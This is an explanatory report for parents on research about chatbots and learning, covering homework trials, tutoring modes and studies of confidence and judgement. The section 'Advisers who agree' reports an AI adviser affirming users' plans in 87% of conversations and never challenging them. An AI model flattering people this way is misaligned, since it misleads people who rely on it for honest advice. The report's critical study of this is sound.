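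Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who scored 56.3%. This was a gain of 0.27 SD, compared with 0.25 SD in an earlier draft by Contractor and Reyes from March 2026. On a longer test a week later, the lead was 5.1 points, about three quarters of the original. This was again 0.27 SD because scores on the longer test were less spread out. The essays that the AI group wrote without help were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

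The first test had only five questions, so 6.7 points is about a third of one question. Students with AI were also nearly 13 percentage points more likely to cheat on it. The researchers estimate that cheating explains at most a third of the first gain, and it can't explain the lead a week later.

They then read the ChatGPT conversations to see how students had used it. About half of the users had asked it to explain things, while about a third had it do the work for them. A week later, the students who had asked for explanations were 0.29 SD ahead of the students without AI, and those who had it do the work were 0.19 SD ahead. This order is expected, but the groups were too small to show a real difference, and the students had chosen how to use the tool. The early lead in essay quality among students who had ChatGPT do the work had disappeared.

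For families, the most important detail of the trial is that everyone spent about the same time on the task, because there was little else to do in the room. Students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. At home, a student who finishes early can stop, and Chinese AI users finished in about two thirds of the time. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result doesn't mean widespread AI use will raise learning.

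### Smaller trials in Tokyo and Budapest

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two small trials at Komazawa University in Tokyo, which suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on the task. Undergraduates learned to write essays (50 students) or format academic references (65 students), with or without Google's chatbot, and did the same kind of task unaided 14 days later. The essay writers scored about the same with AI (6.50) as without it (6.23), though a trial this small could have missed a moderate effect. On references, students who had used AI scored 5.98 and the others 7.54, a gap of 1.3 standard deviations. Formatting references means applying strict rules, and students who let the chatbot apply them had little reason to learn them.

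A trial in Budapest mostly shows how hard such research is to run. Benedek and Sziklai (2025), in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, randomly assigned about a hundred students on a mathematical business course at Corvinus University to study and take exams with or without AI. The researchers gave extra points to whichever group did worse. Students still complained to the press and to a government minister's office, and a week before the exam period the university let everyone use AI.

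On a paper test of 50 true-or-false questions without AI, the original AI group averaged 30.1 correct answers and the other group 27.7. Guessing every answer would average 25. If students guessed whenever they didn't know, the first group knew about 10 answers and the second about 5. The trial can't support Benedek and Sziklai's conclusion that free use of AI greatly reduces knowledge, because the AI group did slightly better, the paper test was worth only 10 points out of 100, and no earlier class had taken it for comparison. The scores do suggest that students learn little for an exam when they can use a chatbot during it.

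### Why pooled reviews don't settle it

When studies disagree, researchers often pool them in a meta-analysis, which converts each result to standard deviations (SD) and averages them. In 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan pooled 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning by 0.867 SD, a very large gain. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* reports many mistakes in how they took data from the studies. The journal retracted the review in April 2026 because its editor no longer trusted the analysis, Government Technology reported. The review had drawn some 400,000 views by then.

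NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, argues that the retraction reflects a wider problem, since studies of AI in education vary greatly in quality. *The 50 Percent Problem* cites a Stanford survey of the field in which only 20 of more than 800 studies could show cause and effect. Averaging many weak studies gives a result that looks precise but may still be wrong. A pooled figure is also a poor measure of learning if some of the studies used marks for work that students had done with the chatbot's help.

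Contractor and Reyes pooled only randomised trials, 13 in all, and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. That average is more believable, but the trials tested very different products and ways of using them. The losses often came from trials where AI could do the practice for students, as with the open chatbot in Turkey. The gains often came from trials where students used AI as a coach, such as a tutor built around a course textbook, which raised exam scores by 0.34 SD. If one trial finds a loss of 0.2 SD and another a gain of 0.4 SD, the average is a gain of 0.1 SD, which describes neither group of students.

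*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* compared studies by subject, length, type of task and chatbot version to look for what explains such differences. It found no significant differences between these groups, but there were so few good studies of each kind that it could easily have missed real ones.

### What could reconcile the results

The clearest pattern across the studies is that students lose when the chatbot does the thing that the test later asks them to do.

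| Study | Students | What AI mostly replaced | Unaided result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Turkish secondary school | Solving maths problems | 17% lower |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Chinese secondary school | Homework in all subjects | 20% lower |
| *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, references | Japanese undergraduates | Applying formatting rules | 1.3 SD lower |
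| *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, essays | Japanese undergraduates | Part of the essay writing | No clear difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | American undergraduates | Some drafting, with more reading | 0.27 SD higher |

Students at Middlebury were tested on their knowledge of carbon capture, which they could learn by reading an explanation, whereas students in Turkey had to solve problems on their exam, which they could learn to do only by solving problems themselves. A history student may therefore gain from asking a chatbot to explain the causes of a war, but having it write her essay will probably hurt her if the exam is also an essay.

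Age and prior knowledge may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. The undergraduates had years of practice at studying, and the youngest Chinese students lost the most from using AI. However, teachers in the county said older students did more of their work under supervision and had less freedom to use AI, so the effects of age and supervision are hard to separate. At Middlebury, the weakest students gained the least from AI, while in China the strongest students lost the most. Both results could be explained by strong students learning more from good explanations and from doing homework, so that they lose more by skipping it.

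Supervision helps explain why studies in the laboratory and at home give different results. Proctors watched the Middlebury students, who could win money by doing well, while a teenager with a lot of homework has good reasons to finish quickly. Length of use matters too. Chinese students lost little in the first month and the full amount only after about six months, so a trial lasting one afternoon would miss most of the loss and any long-term benefit.

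Only the Turkish trial varied the chatbot's behavior while keeping everything else the same. No trial has yet done this for age, supervision or length of use, so these explanations are reasonable guesses.

### What a homework mark still tells a parent

Among Chinese AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores went with lower exam scores, so parents can't take a run of excellent homework as good news without checking. Teachers may not notice a decline because each sees only one subject, and a 20% fall in one subject over six months doesn't stand out. Such falls appeared in about 4% of monthly records even among students who weren't using AI. Parents see all the subjects, but they can easily blame a decline over half a year on a harder syllabus.

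A quick check is to change the numbers in two questions from last week's homework and ask the child to answer them on paper with no phone nearby. The coat question, for example, could become £63 after a 30% reduction, making the original price £90. A single wrong answer means little, but if her homework marks stay around 90% and she can do fewer than half of the changed questions, she is probably not doing the practice. Her marks in supervised class tests, which the school already has, are a better guide.

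## Learning from chatbots built to teach

In the Turkish trial, students who used the chatbot that gave hints avoided the harm caused by the open one, but they learned no more than students with textbooks. Several companies now sell or give away tutoring modes that also give hints, and researchers have tested some of them in schools.

### How a tutoring mode works

A tutoring mode often differs from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the company worked with teachers and learning researchers on instructions that make ChatGPT ask guiding questions, give hints and quiz the student. OpenAI warned that this approach would make ChatGPT's behaviour vary between conversations, and planned to train the behaviour into its models later.

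For each exercise, the developer of a school product can store the correct solution, common student mistakes and a hint for each mistake, and pass these to the model along with the student's answer. The model then has less to work out.

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. A general chatbot multiplies out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 18, adds 12, divides by 3 and gives x = 10. It explains each line, and the student can copy the solution in seconds.

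A chatbot in tutoring mode asks a student how she would start solving 3(x − 4) = 18. She makes the common mistake of multiplying only the x by 3 and writes 3x − 4 = 18. The chatbot first asks which parts of the bracket the 3 applies to. If that doesn't help, it suggests writing (x − 4) out three times and counting the fours. If she is still stuck, it solves a different equation in full, such as 2(y − 5) = 14, and sends her back to her own. When she reaches 10, it asks her to check the answer in the original equation. Then it gives her 5(x + 2) = 45 to solve without help.

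That last problem is the real check, because a student can get through a series of hints by agreeing with each one or by typing "idk" until they run out.

### What families can get

| Product | Who can use it | Cost | How a student gets plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study mode | Anyone with a ChatGPT account | Free | Deletes the "Study" tag from the message box |
| Gemini Guided Learning | Anyone with a Gemini account | Free | Starts an ordinary chat |
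| Claude's learning mode | Adults with a Claude account | Free | Changes the setting |
| Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy | Pupils whose school pays, and families who subscribe | Paid, though Khan Academy's exercises are free | Opens another chatbot |

OpenAI offers parents the most control. It began releasing a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 August 2026, on free and paid plans (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*). When a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can steer the conversation towards study mode, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents can also set "Study hours", during which new conversations start in study mode.

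OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* says that Study hours don't apply to existing conversations, so a teenager can get around them by returning to an old chat. They also don't cover project folders or customised versions of ChatGPT, and study mode sometimes gives a direct answer. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* points out that the controls work only while the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked.

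### Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) reports the most encouraging large trial of a tutoring mode that families can also use, Gemini's Guided Learning. The trial ran from October to December 2025 and included 1,763 students aged 13 or over, in 48 classes at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. The other classes had normal lessons.

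Teachers ran the Gemini lessons. They set the goal, wrote the opening prompts in advance and put students in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, where one typed and the other took notes. The teachers then led a class discussion. Each school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults. The researchers had locked the accounts to Guided Learning, so nobody could switch to a mode that simply gives answers.

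The Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher on a maths test that an outside firm wrote and marked without knowing who had used the chatbot. That gain would move a student in the middle of a class of 100 up about 10 places. Because the researchers assigned whole classes, and only 48 of them, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

Google & Fab AI also express the result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That sounds much larger than ten places in a class of 100 because the conversion assumes that students in poorer countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year.

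Classes used the tool for an average of about 15 hours, compared with the 12 requested, and 69% of students reached 12 hours. Only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, though the researchers used another Gemini model to classify the messages.

Students who were already good at maths gained the most. The estimated gain rose by 0.195 SD for each SD of earlier skill, from about 0.06 SD for a student one SD below average to roughly 0.45 SD for a student one SD above. Google & Fab AI suspect that weak reading, little experience with computers and low motivation held some students back.

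The Gemini classes also got devices, paired work and carefully planned lessons, so the trial can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the chatbot. Doing so would have required a third group of classes that did the same paired lessons from worksheets.

### The rural China trial did not test a chatbot

*Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial, randomly assigned 315 primary-school classes in rural China, with 8,647 pupils, to AI software that personalised their practice, similar software that didn't, or other activities. The personalised software produced no significant gain, and the trial was large enough to rule out more than a trivial one.

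Loyalka (2021), in *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech*, registered the tool as "adaptive learning software", which normally chooses each exercise according to how the pupil did on earlier ones and doesn't hold a conversation. Pupils used it from April to June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A reader could easily mistake the paper for evidence about chatbots, because it appears among the randomised trials in Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository*, a university database of research on AI in education. The trial is still a useful warning about products that advertise "personalised" practice, because the version without personalisation did at least as well.

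The repository listed 172 studies under randomised trials in December 2026. Fewer than 172 of these are evidence about tutoring, since the list includes a programme for preventing depression and a lesson-planning tool for teachers.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest school trial of an AI tutor, which ran for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen year groups, these pupils spent the session practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, the AI tutor, which gave hints but not answers. In the other year groups, the sessions continued as before, often with different maths software.

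The Khanmigo groups gained about 0.06 SD more per school year on the district's usual maths tests, and about 0.08 SD more in the second year. Khanmigo may not have caused any of this, because students made similar gains per hour of practice on Khan Academy without it. Each hour raised scores by about 0.007 SD in the Khanmigo groups, while researchers had estimated 0.005 SD without Khanmigo for the average classroom and 0.009 SD for classrooms that used Khan Academy well.

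Records from the second year show that pupils made little use of the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the typical pupil sent no messages on two thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Others were requests for essays or jokes.

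Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, replied in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He prefers a figure of 0.14 SD, for a full year of participation, and stresses that 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in the comparison groups. The second point is fair. But the 0.14 comes from dividing the second-year effect by 61%, the share of assigned pupils still attending the sessions, which overstates the benefit if pupils who had left kept some of what they learned. Neither point is evidence that the tutor, Khanmigo, helped, because the figure covers the exercises and Khanmigo together.

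Khan also said that pupils had to open the tutor themselves, and that Khan Academy has since made it part of practice. This may not lead pupils to use it more. In January 2026, Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low found no change in how often pupils wrote to the tutor. But the fuller redesign reached schools after the trial ended.

A separate experiment in the same district tested the chatbot's effect on its own. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 pupils one lesson on a maths practice program, half of them with an AI tutor beside the exercises. Some pupils also had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, so that copying one answer wouldn't be enough.

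Pupils with the tutor completed about one fewer question but were more likely to correct a mistake on their next attempt. A week later, among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those who had used the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a question like the first exercise they had done. That difference was barely statistically significant, and they did no better on a topic they hadn't practised.

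### What the gains were measured against

Two earlier African trials reported gains at least as large as Sierra Leone's. In Benin City, Nigeria, secondary school volunteers used ChatGPT under a teacher's guidance in twelve 90-minute English sessions after school. They gained 0.31 SD, according to the World Bank article on the Chinese homework study. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp. Students used it for an hour a week during study hall and gained 0.36 SD. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a quarter of the participants dropped out, and the rest improved by about five questions out of 35, compared with two in the comparison group.

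The comparisons explain much of the difference from Tennessee:

| Trial | What the comparison group did | Gain for the tutor group | Who funded or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, Henkel and colleagues | Ordinary study hall | 0.36 SD | Included staff of Rising Academies, which created Rori |
| Nigeria | No extra sessions | 0.31 SD | World Bank |
| Sierra Leone, Google & Fab AI | Normal maths lessons | 0.26 SD | Google and the Gates Foundation |
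| Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low | Other remedial teaching and software | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Foundations and research councils |
| Tennessee, Oreopoulos and colleagues | The same program without the tutor | About 3 points on one question | Foundations and research councils |

The gains from chatbot tutors shrink as the help students would otherwise get improves. Students in Ghana and Nigeria got extra teaching time, which would probably have helped even if they had spent it on a workbook. Students in Tennessee were already getting remedial help, so the tutor could add less.

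The two trials involving a company or the tool's maker both found large gains, which could suggest bias, but the World Bank found an equally large gain. The choice of comparison therefore seems to matter more than the sponsor, although a sponsor can influence that choice.

British researchers compared an AI tutor with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, describes a trial in five secondary schools. When a pupil's wrong answer revealed a misconception, a text chat opened with either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. An expert checked every message the model drafted. Pupils did at least as well with the AI drafts as with human tutors, but this was measured by their next answers on the platform, not by a later exam. The trial also provides little evidence about unsupervised chatbots. Eedi's *Launched* announces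 a larger trial that will use a separate test, with 1,525 students in ten schools over 12 weeks.

### A child alone at home

In all these trials, students used the tutor at school at a set time. Adults chose the tool and usually the topic. In Sierra Leone, they also wrote the opening questions, which many children find hard to come up with on their own.

At home, the child has to decide to start, to keep going after a mistake and to avoid the plain chatbot. The Tennessee records suggest that many won't, since most pupils ignored the tutor even in a supervised room where it was one click away. An AI reading tutor for American schoolchildren fared worse. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that the researchers wanted pupils to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according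 to LA School Report.

A chatbot that helps the children who use it can have little effect on average if few children use it. Google & Fab AI estimate that 12 hours of Guided Learning raised students' scores in Sierra Leone by 0.38 SD, and note that voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. If 5% of children with free access put in the 12 hours at home and gained as much, the average gain across all the children would be 0.05 × 0.38, or about 0.02 SD. The 5% would probably be children who were already doing well.

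Some things could go better at home, where a child has the device to herself, can take as long as she likes over a step and can ask a basic question without classmates hearing. The trial that comes closest to testing this is in three counties of Shaanxi, China, and is described in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI, Home Tutoring, and Primary School Students' Academic Performance* (2025). It gives primary pupils AI help with homework, also guides their parents, and was planned to end in July 2026. Another registered trial, Chen's *Learning with Machines* (2026), has ninth-graders use the chatbot Doubao at school instead, in a daily two-hour session.

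### Cheap help, if students use it

The main argument for AI tutors is that they cost less than human tutors. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 SD on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars a student each year, while Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15. If human tutoring costs $3,000 a student, $1,000 pays for a third of a place, equivalent to a gain of 0.1 SD for one student. The same $1,000 spent on Khan Academy with Khanmigo would give 66 students gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD each. The low cost is one reason governments buy such tools for whole school systems. It appeals most where schools can't find enough qualified teachers, as in rural Sierra Leone, where teachers also said that Gemini had shown them new ways to teach familiar topics.

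However, the $15 doesn't cover devices or the time of the adult in the room, and most of the benefit may come from ordinary practice software, which is also cheap. The Sierra Leone trial relied on teachers, even though a shortage of teachers is part of the argument, and the weakest students, who most need a tutor, gained the least.

Sceptics reply that few children will use a tutor that makes them work, and that companies run many of the encouraging trials. Khan Academy's leaders have called Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students. Supporters can answer that use depends on how it is organised, since students in Sierra Leone used Gemini for longer than the researchers had asked. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from a trial of supervised Khan Academy practice in India, where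 Khan puts the gain at 0.45 SD. But in the reading-tutor trial, adding people to encourage the pupils raised use without raising test scores. Supervision at school also offers little to a child who has only a free account at home.

Google and Fab AI took precautions in their company-run research by registering their analysis plan in advance and having an outside firm handle the testing. Google still chose which product to test and what to compare it with. The company is running further trials of Guided Learning in other countries and has promised to publish reports as they progress.

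## Effects on effort, confidence and judgement

Families constantly judge whether a student has understood something and whether a piece of advice is right for that particular child. Test scores don't measure these judgements, and a chatbot can make both feel settled before anyone has thought about them.

### How help can feel like understanding

Students can't directly check whether they know a method, so they guess, largely from how easy the material is to follow. This works fairly well with a textbook, since a page that a student finds hard is probably one she hasn't understood. But a chatbot will rephrase an explanation until it reads smoothly. The ease then comes from the writing and is a poor guide to what she knows.

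Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with the equations 2x + y = 11 and x − y = 1. The chatbot adds them to get 3x = 12, so x is 4 and y is 3. She follows every line, but the hard part was deciding to add the equations, and the chatbot did that. If the next pair is 3x + 2y = 16 and x + 2y = 8, she has to see for herself that subtracting works better. She might not, and because the first solution was so easy to follow, she had no reason to expect difficulty.

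Experiments suggest that people misjudge work they do with AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logic problems, but they overestimated how well they had done. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes a similar pattern across several studies, in which people adopted AI output with little scrutiny and became more confident.

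A committee of staff and students at MIT (2026) warned that a right answer from a chatbot can create an "illusion of learning". Its report, which drew on surveys and listening sessions at the university, also mentions signs that AI is undermining students' confidence. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, because a student can be very sure of an essay she wrote with ChatGPT and still doubt that she could write one without it.

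### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people try less hard after a chatbot has helped them. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays adults to take part in research.

In the first experiment, all participants worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and progressing to three-step calculations. The AI group could use GPT-5 for the first 12. It had already been given each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Pay didn't depend on the answers and participants could skip problems, so the researchers treated a skipped problem as a decision not to try.

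| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row overstates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more people who were weak at the problems in the AI group. The second experiment replaced the rule with a short test given before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved then fell from 17 percentage points to 6, which is less than a fifth of a problem on a set of three, and the difference in skipping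 was small enough to be due to chance.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who never had AI. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the chatbot at all, and they solved 89%. That was 12 points higher than the comparison group, though both had solved fractions unaided. People who turned down the chatbot were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with, and those who asked it for answers were probably less keen or worse at them. The test beforehand had only three easy problems, so it could have missed these differences.

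Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect that speed, so ordinary effort feels excessive. People who never struggle alone also never find out what they can manage. The experiments didn't test either explanation. They lasted about a quarter of an hour, with the test straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The participants were paid a flat rate and lost the tool without warning, so they may also have cared less about the last three problems than a pupil with an exam coming up would.

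### Same marks, more confidence

Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield (2025), in *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, followed two sections of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst for a semester. The students were undergraduates, so this is also evidence about adults. Rojas taught both sections on the same days, with the same assignments. The 29 students in one section could use AI if they said how they had used it, and got half a lecture of advice on using it well. The 28 students in the other section were not allowed to use AI and got advice on studying without it.

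Both sections sat two paper exams without notes or technology. After adjusting for earlier grades and background, the AI section scored 1.6 points higher on one exam and 2.0 points lower on the other, with a margin of error of about five points. The study found no effect on exam scores, though it was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

UMass Amherst's announcement, *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, says that AI improved students' confidence. Students rated how harmful or helpful AI was to their confidence in a subject, from −10 to 10, thinking about their *other* courses. The section that used AI gave higher ratings by the end, though the difference passed only a loose test of statistical significance. These students believed that AI helped their confidence, but the study didn't check whether they were more confident in economics, or whether that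 confidence was justified.

The AI section also reported spending fewer hours on the course outside class. If that is right, the students got the same marks for less work, which is a benefit. But the hours are the students' own estimates, the instructor chose which section could use AI, and the researchers think many students in the other section used it for homework anyway. The study is therefore probably closer to a comparison of guided and unguided AI use than of AI and no AI.

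### Offloading and surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, proposed the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without forming a view of one's own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person keeps thinking with what the tool produces. A father who has a chatbot put four colleges' fees into one table and then weighs the costs himself is offloading. He surrenders if he asks the chatbot which college to choose and just writes down the name it gives.

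Shaw and Nave made a chatbot give some wrong answers on purpose, because when it is right, people who check its answer and people who don't will hand in the same thing. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £2.20 together, the notebook costs £2 more than the pen, and the question is how much the pen costs. Most people first think of 20p, but the answer is 10p. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory solved seven puzzles, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

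| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65 without it. Chatbot users solved only about 51% of the puzzles because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and their confidence rose by roughly twice as much as their accuracy.

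The 80% figure probably exaggerates surrender. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones. Someone who thought of 20p before the chatbot gave the same answer would count as having followed bad advice, although she had done some thinking. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because it shows that using the chatbot led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

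In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Students had told the MIT committee that they were most tempted to offload when they feared missing a deadline, but these people opened the chatbot slightly less often than those with unlimited time (50% of puzzles against 54%), perhaps because half a minute was too short to ask. In the third experiment, which had 450 online participants, some people earned 20 cents for each right answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among the others, but still followed most of it. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so it is unclear which helped.

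Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. All the participants came from a university laboratory or Prolific. A chatbot in 2026 will also rarely get a puzzle like the one about the pen wrong, so the experiments are more relevant to questions that chatbots do get wrong, such as those about a grant limit or a college's entry rules.

### Advisers who agree

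Unlike puzzles, many of the questions parents ask about their children have no right answer, and with these questions there is a risk that the chatbot will repeat the parents' own opinions back to them.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human advisers on a decision of this type. The researchers recruited 572 people through Prolific, with an average age of 39, and about 150 of them acted as advisers. The others were asked how much of a possible £97 prize, which was real money for the winner, they would give to a malaria charity. Before answering, some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some chatted with a human adviser and some had no discussion.

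People rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers by about 0.9 to 1 SD, which means the typical AI adviser outscored more than four fifths of the humans on each measure. They also rated it as more sycophantic, and the transcripts support this. The AI affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, and it never openly challenged anyone. Across both kinds of adviser, people who found their adviser more sycophantic also found them less manipulative.

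None of this detectably changed what people did with the money. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. Most people had a figure in mind before the chat and stayed near it. A parent choosing a school may start with a weaker opinion, so agreement could influence the decision more.

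The chatbot adapted considerably to the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested a figure, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

Suppose two parents disagree about whether to move their 13-year-old son to a selective school. He does well without trying and has a close group of friends. His mother tells a chatbot that he is coasting and that a selective school would stretch him, and asks whether she is right to move him. His father tells it that the boy is settled and that a move could unsettle him, and asks whether he is right to keep him where he is. Both descriptions are true, and each parent may get a warm, well-argued yes that looks like an outside opinion.

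Approval from any adviser who nearly always agrees, whether a chatbot or a person, is weak evidence that a plan is good. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 50% chance that her plan is a good one. If a chatbot approves 87% of good plans and 80% of bad ones, its approval should raise her estimate only to 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.80), or 52%. Approval from a blunt friend who approves 70% of good plans and 25% of bad ones should raise it to 74%. All of these rates except the 87% are invented for illustration.

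The parents can test for this by asking about the opposite plan in a new conversation. If the chatbot approves of that plan too, it is agreeing with whoever is typing. It is better to describe the boy without saying what either parent wants, and to ask for the strongest case for each choice.

### Who is typing

Whoever types the prompts decides whose preferences the chatbot receives. In *From Scores to Careers*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 Chinese students, parents and experts about Quark GaoKao, Alibaba's university-application tool before the one in Qwen. Parents did most of the work with the tool, while the students, who were 18 and about to spend four years at university, were little involved. The tool concentrated on exam scores and gave little help with long-term career goals. Interviewees also described misleading recommendations and consultants who used AI irresponsibly.

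In the study's worked example, the tool listed 16 ambitious colleges, 46 realistic ones and 447 safe ones for a student in Henan province with 600 points, ranked 23,638th. That is too many to read about carefully, so the user filters them and sorts them by chance of admission. Whoever sets the filters therefore decides which colleges the student hears about. If a father picks the home province and puts the safest options first, he has made a large part of the decision before his daughter sees the list, even though the list looks like the result of a calculation.

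Parents often have good reasons to be involved, since they usually pay and may know more about work than an 18-year-old does. Thirty-two interviews are too few to show how common the pattern is, and newer tools accept preferences in ordinary language, which could make it easier for students to join in. But a student who hasn't said what she wants can't judge whether the advice fits her. She and her parents could write separate requests, compare them and discuss the differences.

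### The case for handing things over

People have long worried about passing mental work to tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Plato condemned writing for this reason. It also cites two reviews of classroom research on calculators, covering 79 and 54 studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. Calculators are the better precedent because researchers measured their effect. But a calculator only does the arithmetic, so the student still has to work out what to calculate, while a chatbot can do the whole problem from a photograph. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* leaves open whether generative AI will follow the same pattern.

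Deferring to a chatbot can also be sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge, and their figures support this. People with access to a chatbot solved 71.0% of puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so with a chatbot that is right a share *p* of the time they would solve 31.5 + 39.5*p* per cent. This exceeds the 45.8% that people solved alone once *p* is above about 0.36. On these puzzles, then, a chatbot that was wrong nearly two thirds of the time would have done no harm on average, and one that was right 95% of the time would have raised the share solved to about 69%.

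The puzzles were chosen to trip people up, which made it easier for a chatbot to improve on their unaided answers, and people might trust a chatbot less if they noticed it was often wrong. Still, a student without good advice is in much the same position as someone answering those puzzles alone. If her counsellor has 375 students and her parents never went to university, her own guess about where to apply may be poor, and a chatbot that is usually right would improve it. In the donation study, the AI was also much more likely than the human advisers to share facts and give reasons for its suggestions.

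A chatbot's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. A student who follows advice that is right 95% of the time will usually do well, but if she has stopped judging the advice herself, she won't notice when it is wrong.

### Telling harmful offloading from harmless

The most useful question about giving a task to a chatbot is whether the student will need to do it herself later. *Preparing Students for AI-Powered Materials Discovery* (2026) makes this distinction, arguing that offloading helps when it frees effort for harder thinking and harms when students stop practising the reasoning they are supposed to learn. A student loses nothing by having a chatbot turn a list of exam dates into a calendar, but if it decides which topics she finds difficult, she loses the habit of noticing this herself. Adults can easily misjudge this from their own experience because,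 according to a report covered by Fortune (2026), professionals use AI for work they already know how to do, while students use it for work they are still learning.

When a student starts using the chatbot also matters. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* suggests that getting people to think at the start of a task, when they set the goal and break it into parts, may keep them engaged. A student could write an essay plan or a first guess at the answer before opening the chatbot, so that she has something of her own to compare with its response.

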